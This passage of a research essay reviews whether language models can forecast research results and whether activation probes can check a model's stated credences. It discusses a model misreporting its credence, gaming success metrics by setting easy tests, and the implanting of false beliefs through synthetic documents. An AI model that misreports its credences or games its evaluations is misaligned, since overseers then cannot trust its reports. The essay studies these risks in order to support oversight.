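In the simplest test, a model reads two ideas and predicts which one worked better. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, took pairs of methods from conference papers, such as two ways of jailbreaking a model, and removed the results. The winner was the method that had done better on most of the paper's benchmarks. They used 6,000 pairs for training and 1,585 for testing. Every test pair included at least one idea from after June 1, 2024, the training cutoff of their main model, GPT-4.1.

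Like Trehan and Chopra, Wen and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and counted a changed answer as wrong. Leading models of the time got about half the pairs right, even with a tool that found and summarized related papers. After further training on the 6,000 older pairs, GPT-4.1 got 77% right. The weaker GPT-3.5 improved only from 45% to 54% with the same training, so the pairs probably don't contain an easy clue to the answer.

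Wen and colleagues describe the untrained models as no better than random guessing, but the score expected from guessing depends on how the model guesses. Two independent guesses would both be right 25% of the time, while a model that guesses once and keeps its answer would score 50%. A score near 50% could therefore reflect either no skill or some skill combined with a strong preference for one position.

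Experts found the task hard too. Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing (NLP), and five of them judged each of 45 difficult pairs. The experts' majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%) and the trained system on 29 (64.4%). This suggests that the system did better, but the sample is small. Individual experts sided with the majority 75% of the time, not much more than the 69% expected if all five had tossed coins.

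A system could do well on such a test by spotting the newer method, since papers usually report that their own method won. Wen and colleagues checked for this and found similar accuracy whether the newer or the older idea had won. Adding the name of a famous laboratory to the losing idea didn't lead the system to choose it. The system also got 63.6% right on 35 unpublished ideas that researchers had carried out for another study. Unpublished ideas are a fairer test of forecasting because published papers leave out many of the ideas that failed.

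*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) reports similar accuracy from a much smaller model. Its 11,488 pairs come from public leaderboards, and each pair compares two methods on a single benchmark. Training raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from at most 25% to 77.1%. Under the same two-order rule, guessing separately in each order would get 25%. GPT-5 got 61.1% without special training, so by then a general-purpose model had some skill at the task.

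The 77.1% accuracy is weaker evidence about the future than it appears. Mule and colleagues made sure no idea was in both the training and test sets, but the two sets cover the same years. The trained model may have learned which techniques worked best in those years, and someone forecasting next year's results can't yet know which will work best then. On 705 pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, no version of the trained model exceeded 49%. GPT-5 fell to 46%, so those pairs were probably harder, but an overseer still shouldn't assume that accuracy in one field carries over to another.

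The models' explanations were weaker than their answers. One version, trained to reason before answering, reached 71% accuracy, but its reasoning got shorter as training continued. It often ended up justifying its choice by calling one idea more recent, even when neither description contained a date. A correct answer with a poor explanation can still help someone choose between two methods, but it does little to help an overseer decide whether to trust the next answer.

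### Predicting the next score

A funder usually needs to know how large an effect will be, not just which of two methods will perform better. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well models forecast effect sizes as part of a larger study of how well they design experiments. The study used eight research problems on topics such as choosing training data and making models resist adversarial prompts. A model proposed experiments one at a time, a separate coding agent ran them, and the model used the results to decide what to try next, with up to 40 hours of computing on one GPU.

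For the forecasting test, Jaffe and Sherburn used 1,173 experiments from 120 of these runs, covering four of the problems. A model read the problem, the run's earlier experiments with their scores, and a description of the next experiment, then predicted that experiment's score. To compare problems with different scales, Jaffe and Sherburn divided each error by the average change between consecutive scores earlier in the run. For example, if the earlier scores were 0.50, 0.54 and 0.60, the average change is 0.05. A model that predicts 0.63 when the result is 0.65 then has a scaled error of 0.02 / 0.05 = 0.4.

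One naive baseline, which predicted that the next score would equal the last one, had an average error of 0.608. Another, which predicted the best score so far, had an average error of 0.561. Even a perfect forecaster would make some errors, because the same experiment gives slightly different results each time. Jaffe and Sherburn ran 24 experiments nine times each and estimated this unavoidable error at 0.211 or more. The best models closed about half the gap between the last-score baseline and that floor, so their error was roughly 0.41.

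That skill is real but has grown slowly. The error has fallen by about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo, and on the fitted trend models would close 90% of the gap only in October 2030. Meanwhile, models rapidly became more efficient at research. Jaffe and Sherburn measured how much compute each model needed to reach a given score, compared with the best of at least two human experts on each problem. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), and this measure had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

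Part of the contrast comes from measuring efficiency rather than final scores. A model that reaches the expert's score in half the time doubles its efficiency without necessarily ending much higher. Final scores relative to the expert's had doubled only every 14.6 months, and Opus 5.5's final score was only 14% higher than the expert's. Still, a model can design useful experiments without predicting their results very accurately, because it sees each result before choosing the next experiment. A funder choosing a five-year agenda gets far less of this feedback.

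Better forecasting might still help with choosing. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments, it often wrote down numerical predictions and rules for stopping them early. It became about 1.4 times as efficient, but the 95% interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the improvement could be chance. It also searched the literature more widely, so the study can't show which habit, if any, helped.

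### Forecasting and ranking 415 experiments

In all three of those studies, someone else had chosen the problem. In *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), models chose their own questions, then forecast and ranked the experiments they proposed. The study ran in October 2026 with six models: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and Muse Spark 1.3. Each model read seven new NLP papers and their code, and proposed five small experiments inspired by each paper. It did this once alone and once as a team of separate copies: two proposers, a critic and a leader.

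For each experiment, the agent (the single model or the team) wrote down a hypothesis, a method and a registered event, such as "accuracy will fall by more than five percentage points." It then estimated the probability of each event and ranked the five experiments by how worthwhile they were. Another model ran every experiment it could, regardless of rank, using open models of up to 8 billion parameters and at most 45 minutes on a GPU. One refusal left 83 sets of five, or 415 experiments, and all but three produced a result.

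Running the low-ranked experiments too allowed the forecasts about them to resolve and removed the incentive to distort forecasts to get a favorite funded. But the agents knew that their rankings wouldn't affect which experiments ran. They might rank more carefully if they had a real budget.

The agents' forecasts were moderately good, with an average Brier score of 0.192, compared with 0.240 for a baseline that gave every experiment the success rate seen on the other six papers. But the agents gained little from having read the code, searched the literature and designed the experiments. Kanke gave a fresh copy of each model only the paper and the written commitments, and the agents beat these copies by 0.006, which could easily be chance. One reason may be that each commitment had to be detailed enough for another model to carry out, which left the proposer with little private information.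 The average of all six models' forecasts scored better than the agents, at 0.179.

The scores of individual models are harder to compare because each model forecast events it had defined itself. GPT-6 Astra had the best score on its own experiments, 0.120, but its events occurred only 20% of the time, so forecasting 20% every time would have scored 0.16. GPT-6 Luna's events occurred 29% of the time, and it scored 0.251, worse than the roughly 0.21 it would have scored by forecasting 29% every time.

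### Thresholds and informative failures

Whether a registered event occurred also depended heavily on the threshold the agent set. For one paper, four agents tested whether a language model's own prediction errors harm its output more than random errors of the same size. The event occurred for the three agents that set a threshold of five percentage points, but not for the fourth, which set it at eight. Three AI reviewers read all four results as support for the hypothesis, though a table of successes and failures would count the fourth as a failure.

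GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol also set stricter tests, usually requiring one end of a confidence interval, not just the estimate, to pass the threshold. If the estimated difference is seven points and the interval runs from three to eleven, the result passes a simple five-point test but fails the stricter one. Among experiments that the auditors judged sound, results passed the stricter tests 22% of the time and the simple ones 45% of the time. Rewarding models for how often their predictions succeed would therefore encourage them to set easy tests.

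The reviewers found the evidence informative in 50% of the sound experiments whose event did not occur, usually because it counted against the hypothesis, so a funder who treated all of these experiments as wasted would undervalue half of them. The reviewers found the evidence inconclusive in 20% of the sound experiments whose event did occur.

### Choosing the best of five

The rankings were less impressive than the forecasts. Three AI auditors ranked each set of experiments after seeing the results, and the agent's top choice was their favorite in 38% of sets, compared with 20% expected from picking at random. But the experiment the agent had written down first was the favorite almost as often, with a difference of three percentage points (95% interval −8 to 15). Kanke therefore found no good evidence that ranking the experiments improved on taking the agent's first idea, though the interval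 leaves room for a modest benefit.

The agents mostly ranked their experiments in the order they had written them, and ranked the first one highest in 47% of sets. The first experiment also tended to be obvious. Kanke had each of the six models list ten follow-up experiments after reading only the paper, and 61% of the experiments written first were on one of these lists, compared with 35% of those written fifth. On one paper, all eight agents using the four larger models began with the same check of an argument in the appendix.

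Forecasting skill may explain some of the 38%. The event occurred for 47% of the agents' first choices and 29% of their last, so the agents tended to favor experiments that would succeed. The auditors also preferred successful experiments, mostly because these gave clearer evidence. An agent could match the auditors fairly often by predicting success, without judging which question mattered more. When judged more broadly, on whether they were sound, valuable and new, the agents' first choices did no better than random picks.

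Models made all the quality judgments. They rated 194 of the 415 experiments sound, valuable and new, and judged that 73 of those also went beyond the paper in a way few researchers would think of. Two of the three auditing models were also among the six being tested, and models tended to agree more with others from the same company. The auditors agreed moderately on how valuable an experiment was but poorly on whether it had followed its written plan. To test the auditors, Kanke had another model plant errors in ten experiments, and they caught eight.

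The forecasts were scored more objectively than the rankings, because a number from a second run of the code decided whether each event had occurred. The code could still contain mistakes, but the result didn't depend on anyone's taste. By contrast, the 38% measures agreement with AI auditors, and human researchers might prefer different experiments. In TASTE, the best model matched safety researchers' preferences only 60% of the time.

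### When a forecast is enough to choose

Models do better at choosing when all the options pursue the same measurable goal. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) tested this with an agent that writes programs to solve machine-learning tasks. The agent can write a program in minutes, but running it may take hours. At each step, it wrote 15 possible improvements to its current program. A model compared them two at a time in a knockout tournament, and the agent ran only the winner.

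Foster and colleagues used Qwen3.6-27B both to write programs and to choose between them. For the choices, they showed it earlier programs with their scores in the prompt and did no additional training. In early trials, they found that models could not reliably predict a program's actual score, so they asked only which of two programs was more promising.

They tested the method on 20 tasks, using a scale on which 0 was the worst agent's result and 1 was the best published result:

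| How the agent chose which program to run | Average score after 24 hours |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.684 |
| A model compared the programs | 0.711 |
| A model compared them after short pilot experiments | 0.729 |
| Running all 15 and keeping the best on validation data | 0.748 |

The last row is an upper bound, because Foster and colleagues didn't count the time spent running the 14 rejected programs. Reading the programs achieved about 40% of the possible gain over random choice, and adding pilots achieved about 70%, even though the pilots used some of the 24 hours. Both methods reached the random agent's final score in about 15 hours. The advantage is modest, since a guided run would beat an unguided one on a randomly chosen task about 59% of the time, and the 95% intervals only just exclude 50%.

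Pilot experiments also helped in a separate test on 1,000 pairs of programs from earlier runs. Three leading models picked the better program 65% to 67% of the time by reading alone. GPT-5 reached 79% when it could run experiments for five minutes, 83% with half an hour and 84% with four hours. Most of the gain came in the first five minutes, which supports Franzoni and Stephan's advice to pay for a small first step when the chance of success is unclear.

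In this test, Foster and colleagues defined promise on a small scale, counting a program as better if it, or any later program developed from it, reached the highest score. A program could start badly and still be the right choice. As they acknowledge, the original agent had spent more effort on programs with good early scores, giving them more chances to improve. The history of research agendas has the same bias, because early successes attract the people who produce later ones.

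Forecasting and choosing were nearly the same task here because a higher score was always better, so the agent only had to pick the program likely to lead to the highest score. Kanke's agents had to compare experiments on different questions, and ranking a 60% chance of answering one question against a 30% chance of answering another requires judging how much each answer matters. The two studies also used different models and measures, which may explain part of the contrast. But the contrast fits the earlier example of agendas A and B, where forecasts alone were enough to choose only when one agenda was ahead on both outcomes.

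### Ratings before and after the work

Most evaluations of research ideas stop before anyone does the research. To measure how much this matters, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, had 43 researchers carry out ideas that reviewers had already rated. Human experts wrote 19 of the ideas, and an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced the other 24. All proposed new ways of prompting language models. Each researcher received an idea at random, without knowing its source, and spent about 100 hours on it. Reviewers, who also didn't know the ideas' sources, then rated the finished projects.

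| Average rating, 1 to 10 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness, human ideas | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Effectiveness, AI ideas | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall, human ideas | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| Overall, AI ideas | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Reviewers rated the AI ideas higher than the human ideas before the work and slightly lower afterwards, although the later difference could be chance. The drop in the AI ideas' effectiveness ratings is the clearest result because the rating before the work was a forecast, and reviewers had been too optimistic. The average for human ideas barely moved, but that doesn't mean reviewers had identified the good ones, because Si and colleagues found only weak correlations between most ratings before and after the work. Among AI ideas, those that had seemed more exciting tended to receive lower excitement ratings later. Each finished project had only four or five reviews, so disagreement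 between reviewers may partly explain the weak correlations.

The reviewers' comments suggest what went wrong. Before the experiments were run, several reviewers described what an idea would be worth if it succeeded. One said that a project would deserve acceptance at any conference if its experiments worked, but that they might well fail. Splitting the judgment would have recorded that value and the chance of success separately. After the experiments, reviewers also noticed missing comparisons, high computing requirements and weak experiments, which they had rarely mentioned when they saw only the idea.

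Language models have a similar weakness when they review research proposals. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *SoundnessBench* that models are strongly biased toward approving proposals and rate unsound ideas as sound. Suppose that 40 of 100 proposals are sound, and that a model approves 95% of the sound ones and 80% of the unsound ones. It approves 38 sound proposals and 48 unsound ones, so only 44% of the approved proposals are sound, barely more than the 40% among all the proposals.

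Asking the model which of two proposals is better removes some of this bias, since leniency toward both cancels out. Asking for the probability of a defined event lets the overseer measure the model's error. Kanke found that four of the models gave probabilities that were too high on average, while those from Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 were too low. An overseer with enough resolved forecasts could correct for either tendency.

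### Comparing proposals with what researchers did next

Another test uses the later choices of human researchers as the standard. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, gave six models access to papers published through 2025 in four areas of AI and had them write more than 90,000 research proposals. They compared the proposals with papers from 2026, looking for the same problem, motivation, approach and research plan. They also compared the 2026 papers with one another to show how much overlap to expect between researchers in the same field.

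On average, the models' proposals scored 18% of the human level for matching ideas in the 2026 papers. The human level was the papers' own overlap score, which was only 11% to 14%, so this doesn't mean the models anticipated 18% of the ideas. The models identified the problems researchers worked on far more often than the approaches those researchers took. Having the models write up to 17 times as many proposals helped little.

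Matching other researchers is a questionable measure of taste, because fields can follow fashions and good ideas can be unpopular, as the bacterial theory of ulcers once was. To try to allow for this, Zhong and colleagues asked 11 reviewers to rate 192 papers and proposals without knowing which were which. On a 100-point scale, the proposals scored 4 points lower than the papers for presentation but 20 points lower for expected success. The gap in expected success was 26 points for proposals that matched no paper and 15 points for those that matched one, so most of the unmatched ideas were probably not overlooked opportunities.

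These are still predictions of success, because nobody carried out the proposals. Reviewers suspected that AI wrote 86% of the proposals and 39% of the papers, and they may have marked the proposals down for it. The six models did not include the strongest ones of 2026. Llama 4 Scout's ideas matched the papers most often but received the lowest quality ratings, which is a good reason not to treat the matching score as a measure of promise.

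### Alignment outcomes that the tests leave out

Several of these studies include some safety research. Wen and colleagues compared jailbreaking methods, six of the 43 projects in Si and colleagues' study were about safety, and one of Kanke's papers examined whether AI assistants can be trusted under pressure. But the outcomes were benchmark scores, results of short experiments, or reviewers' ratings of projects that took about 100 hours. All the proposals in TASTE were about safety, but nobody carried them out.

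For the earlier chain of forecasts about debate, the tests offer some evidence about how well models might estimate the chance that debate passes its first large experiment. None covers the chance that debate keeps its advantage with much more capable debaters, who don't exist yet. Kanke's limit of 8 billion parameters also excludes any behavior that appears only in larger models. Adoption by a leading developer depends on decisions inside companies, which none of these studies asked models to predict.

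The tests also don't measure whether a safety method keeps working when an AI system is trying to defeat it. A method can pass every experiment with a cooperative system and still fail against one that resists, so ordinary benchmark results are a poor guide to whether it will hold up. Other outcomes the tests omit include a theory that changes how people approach a problem, a negative result that saves a field years of work, and harm from the research itself.

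Many alignment questions also lack an agreed measure of success. In one version of Jaffe and Sherburn's study, models couldn't see how their work would be scored. On four problems, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54, and an older model's fell by a similar proportion. Four problems are too few to be sure of the size of the drop, and the experts had worked with the scores visible. But models choosing between alignment agendas usually wouldn't know how the work would be scored either, and the work would take years instead of hours.

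## Checking each forecast against the model's internal representations

If a model gives a forecast about debate a 40% chance and a probe on its activations gives 15%, the model may be misreporting its credence. The probe could also be inaccurate, or it could be measuring something other than credence. A close match would suggest that the model is reporting its credence honestly, but it wouldn't be evidence that the credence is accurate.

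No published study appears to have probed a model's conditional forecasts about research agendas. The closest studies probe forecasts of news events, the novelty of research ideas, and signs of how often papers will be cited. Most of what researchers know about truth probes comes from tests on much simpler statements.

### Building a truth probe

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, and Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, build their probes in much the same way:

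1. Collect statements that are clearly true or clearly false. The simplest set that Poulis and colleagues use has 1,594 statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true.
2. Run each statement through the model and record the activations at one token, which is a word or part of a word. Researchers usually choose the final token, often a period, because the model has processed the whole statement by then.
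3. Choose a layer, which is one of the successive stages in which the network processes a text. Bao and colleagues compare the distance between the true and false groups with the spread inside each group, and pick the layer where this ratio is highest.
4. Fit a direction that separates the two groups.
5. Test the probe on statements it has not seen, first on the same topic and then on new topics and new kinds of sentence.

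For the fourth step, Poulis and colleagues use logistic regression:

s = w · (h − m)

probability of "true" = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Here h is the list of activations for one statement, m is the average of these lists over all the training statements, and w is the truth direction, the list of weights that the regression finds. In the earlier toy network, if the average activations were zero, the score of 0.7 would become a probability of 0.67.

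Bao and colleagues tested whether the distinction a probe finds between true and false statements comes from the model or from the probe itself. They replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers and repeated the procedure on statements about animals. They measured performance by AUC, here the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. Their four kinds of probe had AUCs between 0.50 and 0.58 on the model with random weights and 1.0 on the real one, so the distinction comes from the model's training.

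They also trained probes on plain statements and tested them on negated ones, such as "The city of Paris is not in France." The probes failed on all six topics with Llama-2-7B but succeeded on all six with the much more capable Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They counted any AUC above 0.5, which is chance level, as success. This is a lenient standard, but the trend suggests that more capable models represent truth more consistently. On Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on plain statements also generalized to question answering.

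### What to train the probe on

An overseer who wants to probe forecasts has to choose labels, and the obvious choice is what actually happened. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) did this in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, using an 8-billion-parameter model already trained to forecast. The questions came from the news, such as which court would hold the first hearing of a rapper charged with a terror offense. The model gave an answer and a probability that it was right, and the probe learned to predict from the model's activations whether the answer would turn out to be right.

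On 302 test questions, with ten answers to each, the model was overconfident. When it stated a probability of about 93%, it was right 70% of the time. The average gap between its stated probabilities and the actual frequencies was 9.3 percentage points, against 4.4 for the probe. But the probe was no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.756 compared with 0.758 for the stated probabilities.

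Sarfati and colleagues conclude that overconfidence is more a failure of self-report than of self-knowledge, but the probe's advantage may come from having learned from thousands of outcomes. Anyone with the same outcomes could correct the stated probabilities directly by reading 93% as 70%. They tried such a correction on mathematics problems. In a model trained to report its confidence well, the corrected probabilities had a slightly smaller calibration error than the probe's (12.5 points against 14.3), although the probe ranked answers better.

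A probe trained on outcomes may also learn to predict the outcomes themselves instead of measuring the model's credence. Suppose that projects with large teams succeed twice as often as others, and that the activations record team size but the model doesn't use it when forecasting. The probe will learn to use this pattern. It may then forecast better than the model, but a gap between their forecasts is no evidence that the model misreported its credence.

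Another experiment by Sarfati and colleagues does link the probe to the model's own forecasts. They removed one news article at a time from the prompt, or inserted a misleading one, and the probe's reading moved in the same direction as the model's stated probability 84% of the time. Removing an article clearly changed the forecast in 460 cases. In 107 of these, the model's written reasoning showed no change, but the probe still moved in the same direction as the forecast 79% of the time. A probe may therefore be more useful for finding what influenced a forecast than for finding its true value.

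The overseer could instead train the probe on the model's stated credences. These labels take no extra work to collect and are available before outcomes are known, but the probe can't expose misreporting because it learns to reproduce whatever the model writes. If the model adds 20 percentage points to its forecast for every agenda it favors, the labels, and therefore the probe's readings, will include the extra 20 points.

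One remedy is to train the probe on topics where the model has no reason to distort its answers, such as the weather, and then apply it to research. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a way this can fail. When a model is following instructions to answer honestly, the true answer is always the one it is supposed to give, so a probe may learn to detect either one. If someone later tells the model to lie, the probe may detect the prescribed lie, making it look as if the model no longer represents the truth. The training examples should therefore include both honest answers and lies told on instruction.

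Training the probe on settled facts avoids both problems, because their labels don't depend on future outcomes or the model's reports. But a direction that separates true from false statements about cities may not measure the model's credence in a statement about 2029. Nearly all settled facts are certain, so the probe's training data contains few examples of a 15% or 40% credence, and an output of 0.67 need not mean that the model's credence is 67%.

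Truth probes may not apply to forecasts. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes that a good truth probe should decline to classify statements that a model could not have learned from its training data. By that standard, a probe should decline to classify a forecast about an experiment that nobody has run. An overseer who uses one on forecasts has to hope that the model's internal direction for "true" also represents "probably true".

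The most promising compromise is to take the direction from settled facts and then fit only a slope and an intercept to convert its scores into probabilities. Bao and colleagues use this kind of conversion, known as Platt scaling, for one of their probes. With just two fitted numbers, the conversion can't pick up much about which teams succeed. To look for misreporting, the overseer should fit them to the model's stated credences on questions where it has no motive to misreport. Fitting them to outcomes would give better forecasts but would also correct the model's honest errors, which the overseer could then mistake for lies.

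### How many resolved cases calibration takes

Whichever target the overseer chooses, someone eventually has to check the probe's calibration against results. The uncertainty in the observed frequency, p, depends on the number of cases, n:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

n = p(1 − p) / (standard error)²

The long-term outcomes of agendas A and B had chances of 5% and 15%. For a standard error of 0.02, the overseer needs about 119 resolved cases with readings near 5% (0.05 × 0.95 / 0.0004) and about 319 with readings near 15% (0.15 × 0.85 / 0.0004). Even with 319 cases, a true frequency of 15% would typically be measured as anything from 11% to 19%. Halving the standard error would take four times as many cases.

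These figures assume that the cases are independent, and research forecasts rarely are. Sarfati and colleagues had 3,020 answers but treated the ten answers to each question as one cluster when calculating margins of error. If an overseer collects five forecasts about each project, and the results within a project have a correlation of 0.5, the required number of cases grows by a factor of 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3, from 319 to 957, which would take about 190 projects.

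Kanke's 412 resolved forecasts covered the whole range of probabilities and came from only seven papers. Alignment research has far fewer than 190 finished projects with comparable forecasts near 15%.

The overseer could calibrate the probe on questions that resolve sooner, such as the results of papers that appeared after the model's training ended, but that calibration may not carry over to other questions. When Sarfati and colleagues applied their probe to questions from Al Jazeera's news coverage, its calibration error rose from 4.4 to 14.0 points. The model's stated probabilities had a larger error, 17.8 points, but a 14-point error is still nearly as large as the 15% chance the overseer wants to check.

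### Harder questions and new instructions

Poulis and colleagues tested how far a truth direction carries over as statements become harder to evaluate. They started with plain facts about cities, then moved to claims that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." They also used sums with one, two or three operations.

In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on plain facts worked well on negated facts and on pairs of facts joined by "and", at least in the middle layers, but did much worse on counting. A probe trained on a harder task, claims about two cities, still had an AUC of only 0.57 on claims about five. The model can check the two-city claims without really counting. A probe trained on the five-city claims themselves reached 0.82, so the activations contained the answer, but along a different direction. On three-step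 sums, even a probe trained on such sums did poorly.

The results also depended on the layer. In early layers, a probe trained on plain facts gave almost perfectly reversed answers on negated ones, apparently because its output depended on the word "not" as well as the truth of the claim. An overseer who tested only plain statements would have seen a near-perfect score and missed the fault.

Instructions also shifted the direction. Poulis and colleagues presented the same statements either alone or after the question "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the two directions were almost perpendicular. A probe trained on bare statements may therefore give misleading readings when the prompt asks for a verdict, though adding the question did help probes trained on two-step sums work on simple facts.

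Forecasts look more like the hard cases. To forecast whether debate will gain ten points by 2029, a model has to combine earlier results with the budget, the deadline and the resolution rule. It may help to probe each step separately. For the three-step chain that ends with a developer adopting debate, the overseer can take a probability reading for each step and multiply the three, instead of relying on the activations to contain the product.

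The models in these tests had only 2 to 9 billion parameters and evaluated each statement without writing out any reasoning. Poulis and colleagues acknowledge that their harder statements were also longer. A larger model might do better, especially if the overseer took the reading after the model had reasoned. But Sarfati and colleagues found that their probes worked about as well at the end of the prompt, before the model began to reason, as they did later.

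Earlier conversation can also affect a probe's reading. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that in dialogues with Qwen2.5-7B, a fixed probe's reading moved with the answer the model kept. It also cites work in which another speaker's assertion shifted a model's representation of whether a claim was true. A reading taken after the model has spent several pages arguing in favor of debate may therefore reflect that position. The overseer should present each forecast as a bare statement in a new conversation.

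### Whether a probe reads belief or truth

In most tests of truth probes, the model's beliefs are correct, so nobody can tell whether a probe detects what the model believes or what is true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) separated the two by giving models false beliefs. They wrote tens of thousands of synthetic documents, such as articles and textbook passages, that presented a false claim as fact, and then trained a model on them. One claim was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

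The training often worked. The model used the false temperature when writing code for a smart oven, and it mostly defended the false claims when another model argued against them. Slocum and colleagues also applied a truth probe trained on general knowledge, which usually classified the implanted claims as true and the original facts as false. The exceptions were mostly absurd claims, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

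This helps an overseer, because the probe tracked what the model seemed to believe rather than what was true. But the probe gave similar readings when Slocum and colleagues only put the false claim in the prompt. The prompted models often abandoned the claim when challenged, so the probe had detected something much shallower than a settled belief. A model that has just read an enthusiastic article about debate could therefore produce a high reading that would disappear after brief criticism.

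Slocum and colleagues then tried to detect the implanted falsehoods. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in Llama 3.1 8B and trained new probes to separate true from false across these topics and 20 ordinary ones. They always tested the probes on a topic left out of training. The probes identified most of the falsehoods, but missed three of the five false claims about events shortly before the end of the model's original training data and all the false claims about events after that date.

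Forecasts are about events after the training data ends. If a developer or an enthusiastic research community has filled that data with confident documents about debate, a probe may be unable to distinguish the resulting belief from one based on good evidence. The overseer would learn the model's credence but not whether to trust it.

When probes did separate the claims, the result was also hard to interpret. Slocum and colleagues found that one of the new probes responded partly to hypothetical scenarios and to how normal a text seemed. Their synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, so the probe may have responded to their style rather than to disbelief. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) raises the related concern that truth probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is. A sentence can sound more or less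 likely than the event it describes, and many grant proposals make unlikely outcomes sound likely.

### An axis for approval and assent

All of this concerns factual statements, but "Debate is a promising agenda" is also an evaluation. *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (Lu, Song and Wang, 2025) gives reason to think that models represent evaluations and factual judgments in overlapping ways.

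Lu and colleagues began with 175 value statements on 40 topics, such as "Abortion should be a legal option." They had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct support or oppose each one by answering A or B, or rate its support from 0 to 9. They chose 134 statements to balance support and opposition, and took the model's activations at the last token before its answer. They then found the direction along which these activations varied most. A statement's position along this direction correlated at 0.89 with the model's choice to support or oppose it.

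The same axis applied to other judgments. Lu and colleagues tested the axis by steering, or adding a multiple of it to the activations while the model runs. Steering in one direction made the model rate news headlines as more positive. It also pushed the model toward the pleasant word in pairs such as "correct" and "incorrect", but had no clear effect on neutral pairs such as "banana" and "apple".

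The model judged 100 statements about alphabetical order, such as "'a' comes before 'b'", and Lu and colleagues found the main axis for those judgments separately from the axis for opinions about matters like abortion. They then scored each alphabet statement on both axes. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.995 despite the difference in subject matter.

The axes had a similarity of only 0.640, so the result doesn't show that the model has a single direction for goodness and truth. A toy example shows how both numbers can be right. Suppose a network has two activations, and all the statements lie on a line from (−1, 0) to (1, 0). The directions (1, 0) and (0.64, 0.77) are about 50 degrees apart, yet they put the statements in exactly the same order, because the statements don't vary in the dimension where the directions differ. A similarity of 0.640 is still far higher than chance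 would produce among thousands of activations. Across the eight models that Lu and colleagues tested, the similarity ranged from 0.382 to 0.804.

Steering along the value axis also changed the model's factual answers. On 30 yes-or-no questions, steering toward the wrong answer made the model more likely to give it, and its written reasoning changed to match. On a question about toads and frogs, it listed their differences when steered toward "no" and cited how biologists classify them when steered toward "yes". In another test, it defended the claim that "ice" comes before "house" in the dictionary by asserting that "i" comes before "h". The overlap therefore affects what the model does, and a plausible explanation from the model doesn't rule out that effect.

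### Whether the axis only encodes the coming answer

Lu and colleagues took the activations just before the model answered, so a skeptic could argue that the axis may encode only the coming "yes" or "no" and nothing about values or truth.

Some of their own results support this. In the letter-order task, scores on the axis perfectly separated Gemma-2 9B's "right" answers from its "wrong" ones (AUC 1.000), but separated true statements from false ones less well (AUC 0.706). The model was correct only 51% of the time, so the scores reflected its answers more than the truth. Seven of the eight models showed this pattern to some degree. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) argues more generally that probes and steering vectors capture answers rather than concepts.

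The axis can't encode a particular word, though, because steering along it affected the positive answer whether that was "A", "M", "right" or a high number. A simple preference for one option would also have affected the choice between "banana" and "apple". In the largest model, Qwen2.5-72B, the scores followed the truth (0.999) more closely than they followed the model's answers (0.938), which would be odd if they only recorded what the model was about to write.

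The evidence best fits an abstract signal of assent or approval that usually determines the answer. Two further tests could help check this. The first reverses the code, so that the model must answer "yes" when a statement is false. This should flip a signal for the coming word but not a signal for agreeing with the statement. The second presents the statement first and takes the reading at its final period, before the model has seen the question and has an answer to prepare.

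Reading bare statements may reduce the problem. Poulis and colleagues found that asking for a verdict changes the truth direction, which suggests that the request itself adds something. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) provide encouraging evidence in *Social Priors*. They trained copies of Qwen3-32B on documents that attributed different motives to the users of AI systems, such as helping others or exploiting them. They then applied to each copy a truth direction that they had fitted in the original model to plain and negated statements about cities and translations. Each copy's readings were highest for the motives in its own documents, and the pattern held when the researchers negated the claims.

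The probe gave high readings for an unpleasant claim in the copy that had read about exploitation, which shouldn't happen if the probe measures only approval. But this copy also scored higher on tests of manipulative and callous traits, so it may have come to disapprove of exploitation less. The experiment can't show whether that explains the readings or whether the probe measures something besides approval.

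### Why a probe on "promising" may read approval

A high reading for "Debate is a promising alignment agenda" on the axis that Lu and colleagues found could reflect expected success, approval of debate's goals or debate's reputation among experts, because each is a reason to agree with the sentence. A model with a 5% forecast of success and strong approval of debate's goals could produce the same reading as one with a 60% forecast and weak approval.

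*Think-Probe-Respond* (Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa, 2026) trained probes to predict human ratings of the novelty of research ideas, using 1,381 ideas rated from 1 to 5. When models gave ratings directly, they mostly chose the middle of the scale and almost never gave the lowest or highest rating correctly. The probes used the extremes more often and beat the best alternative method by 22% on average.

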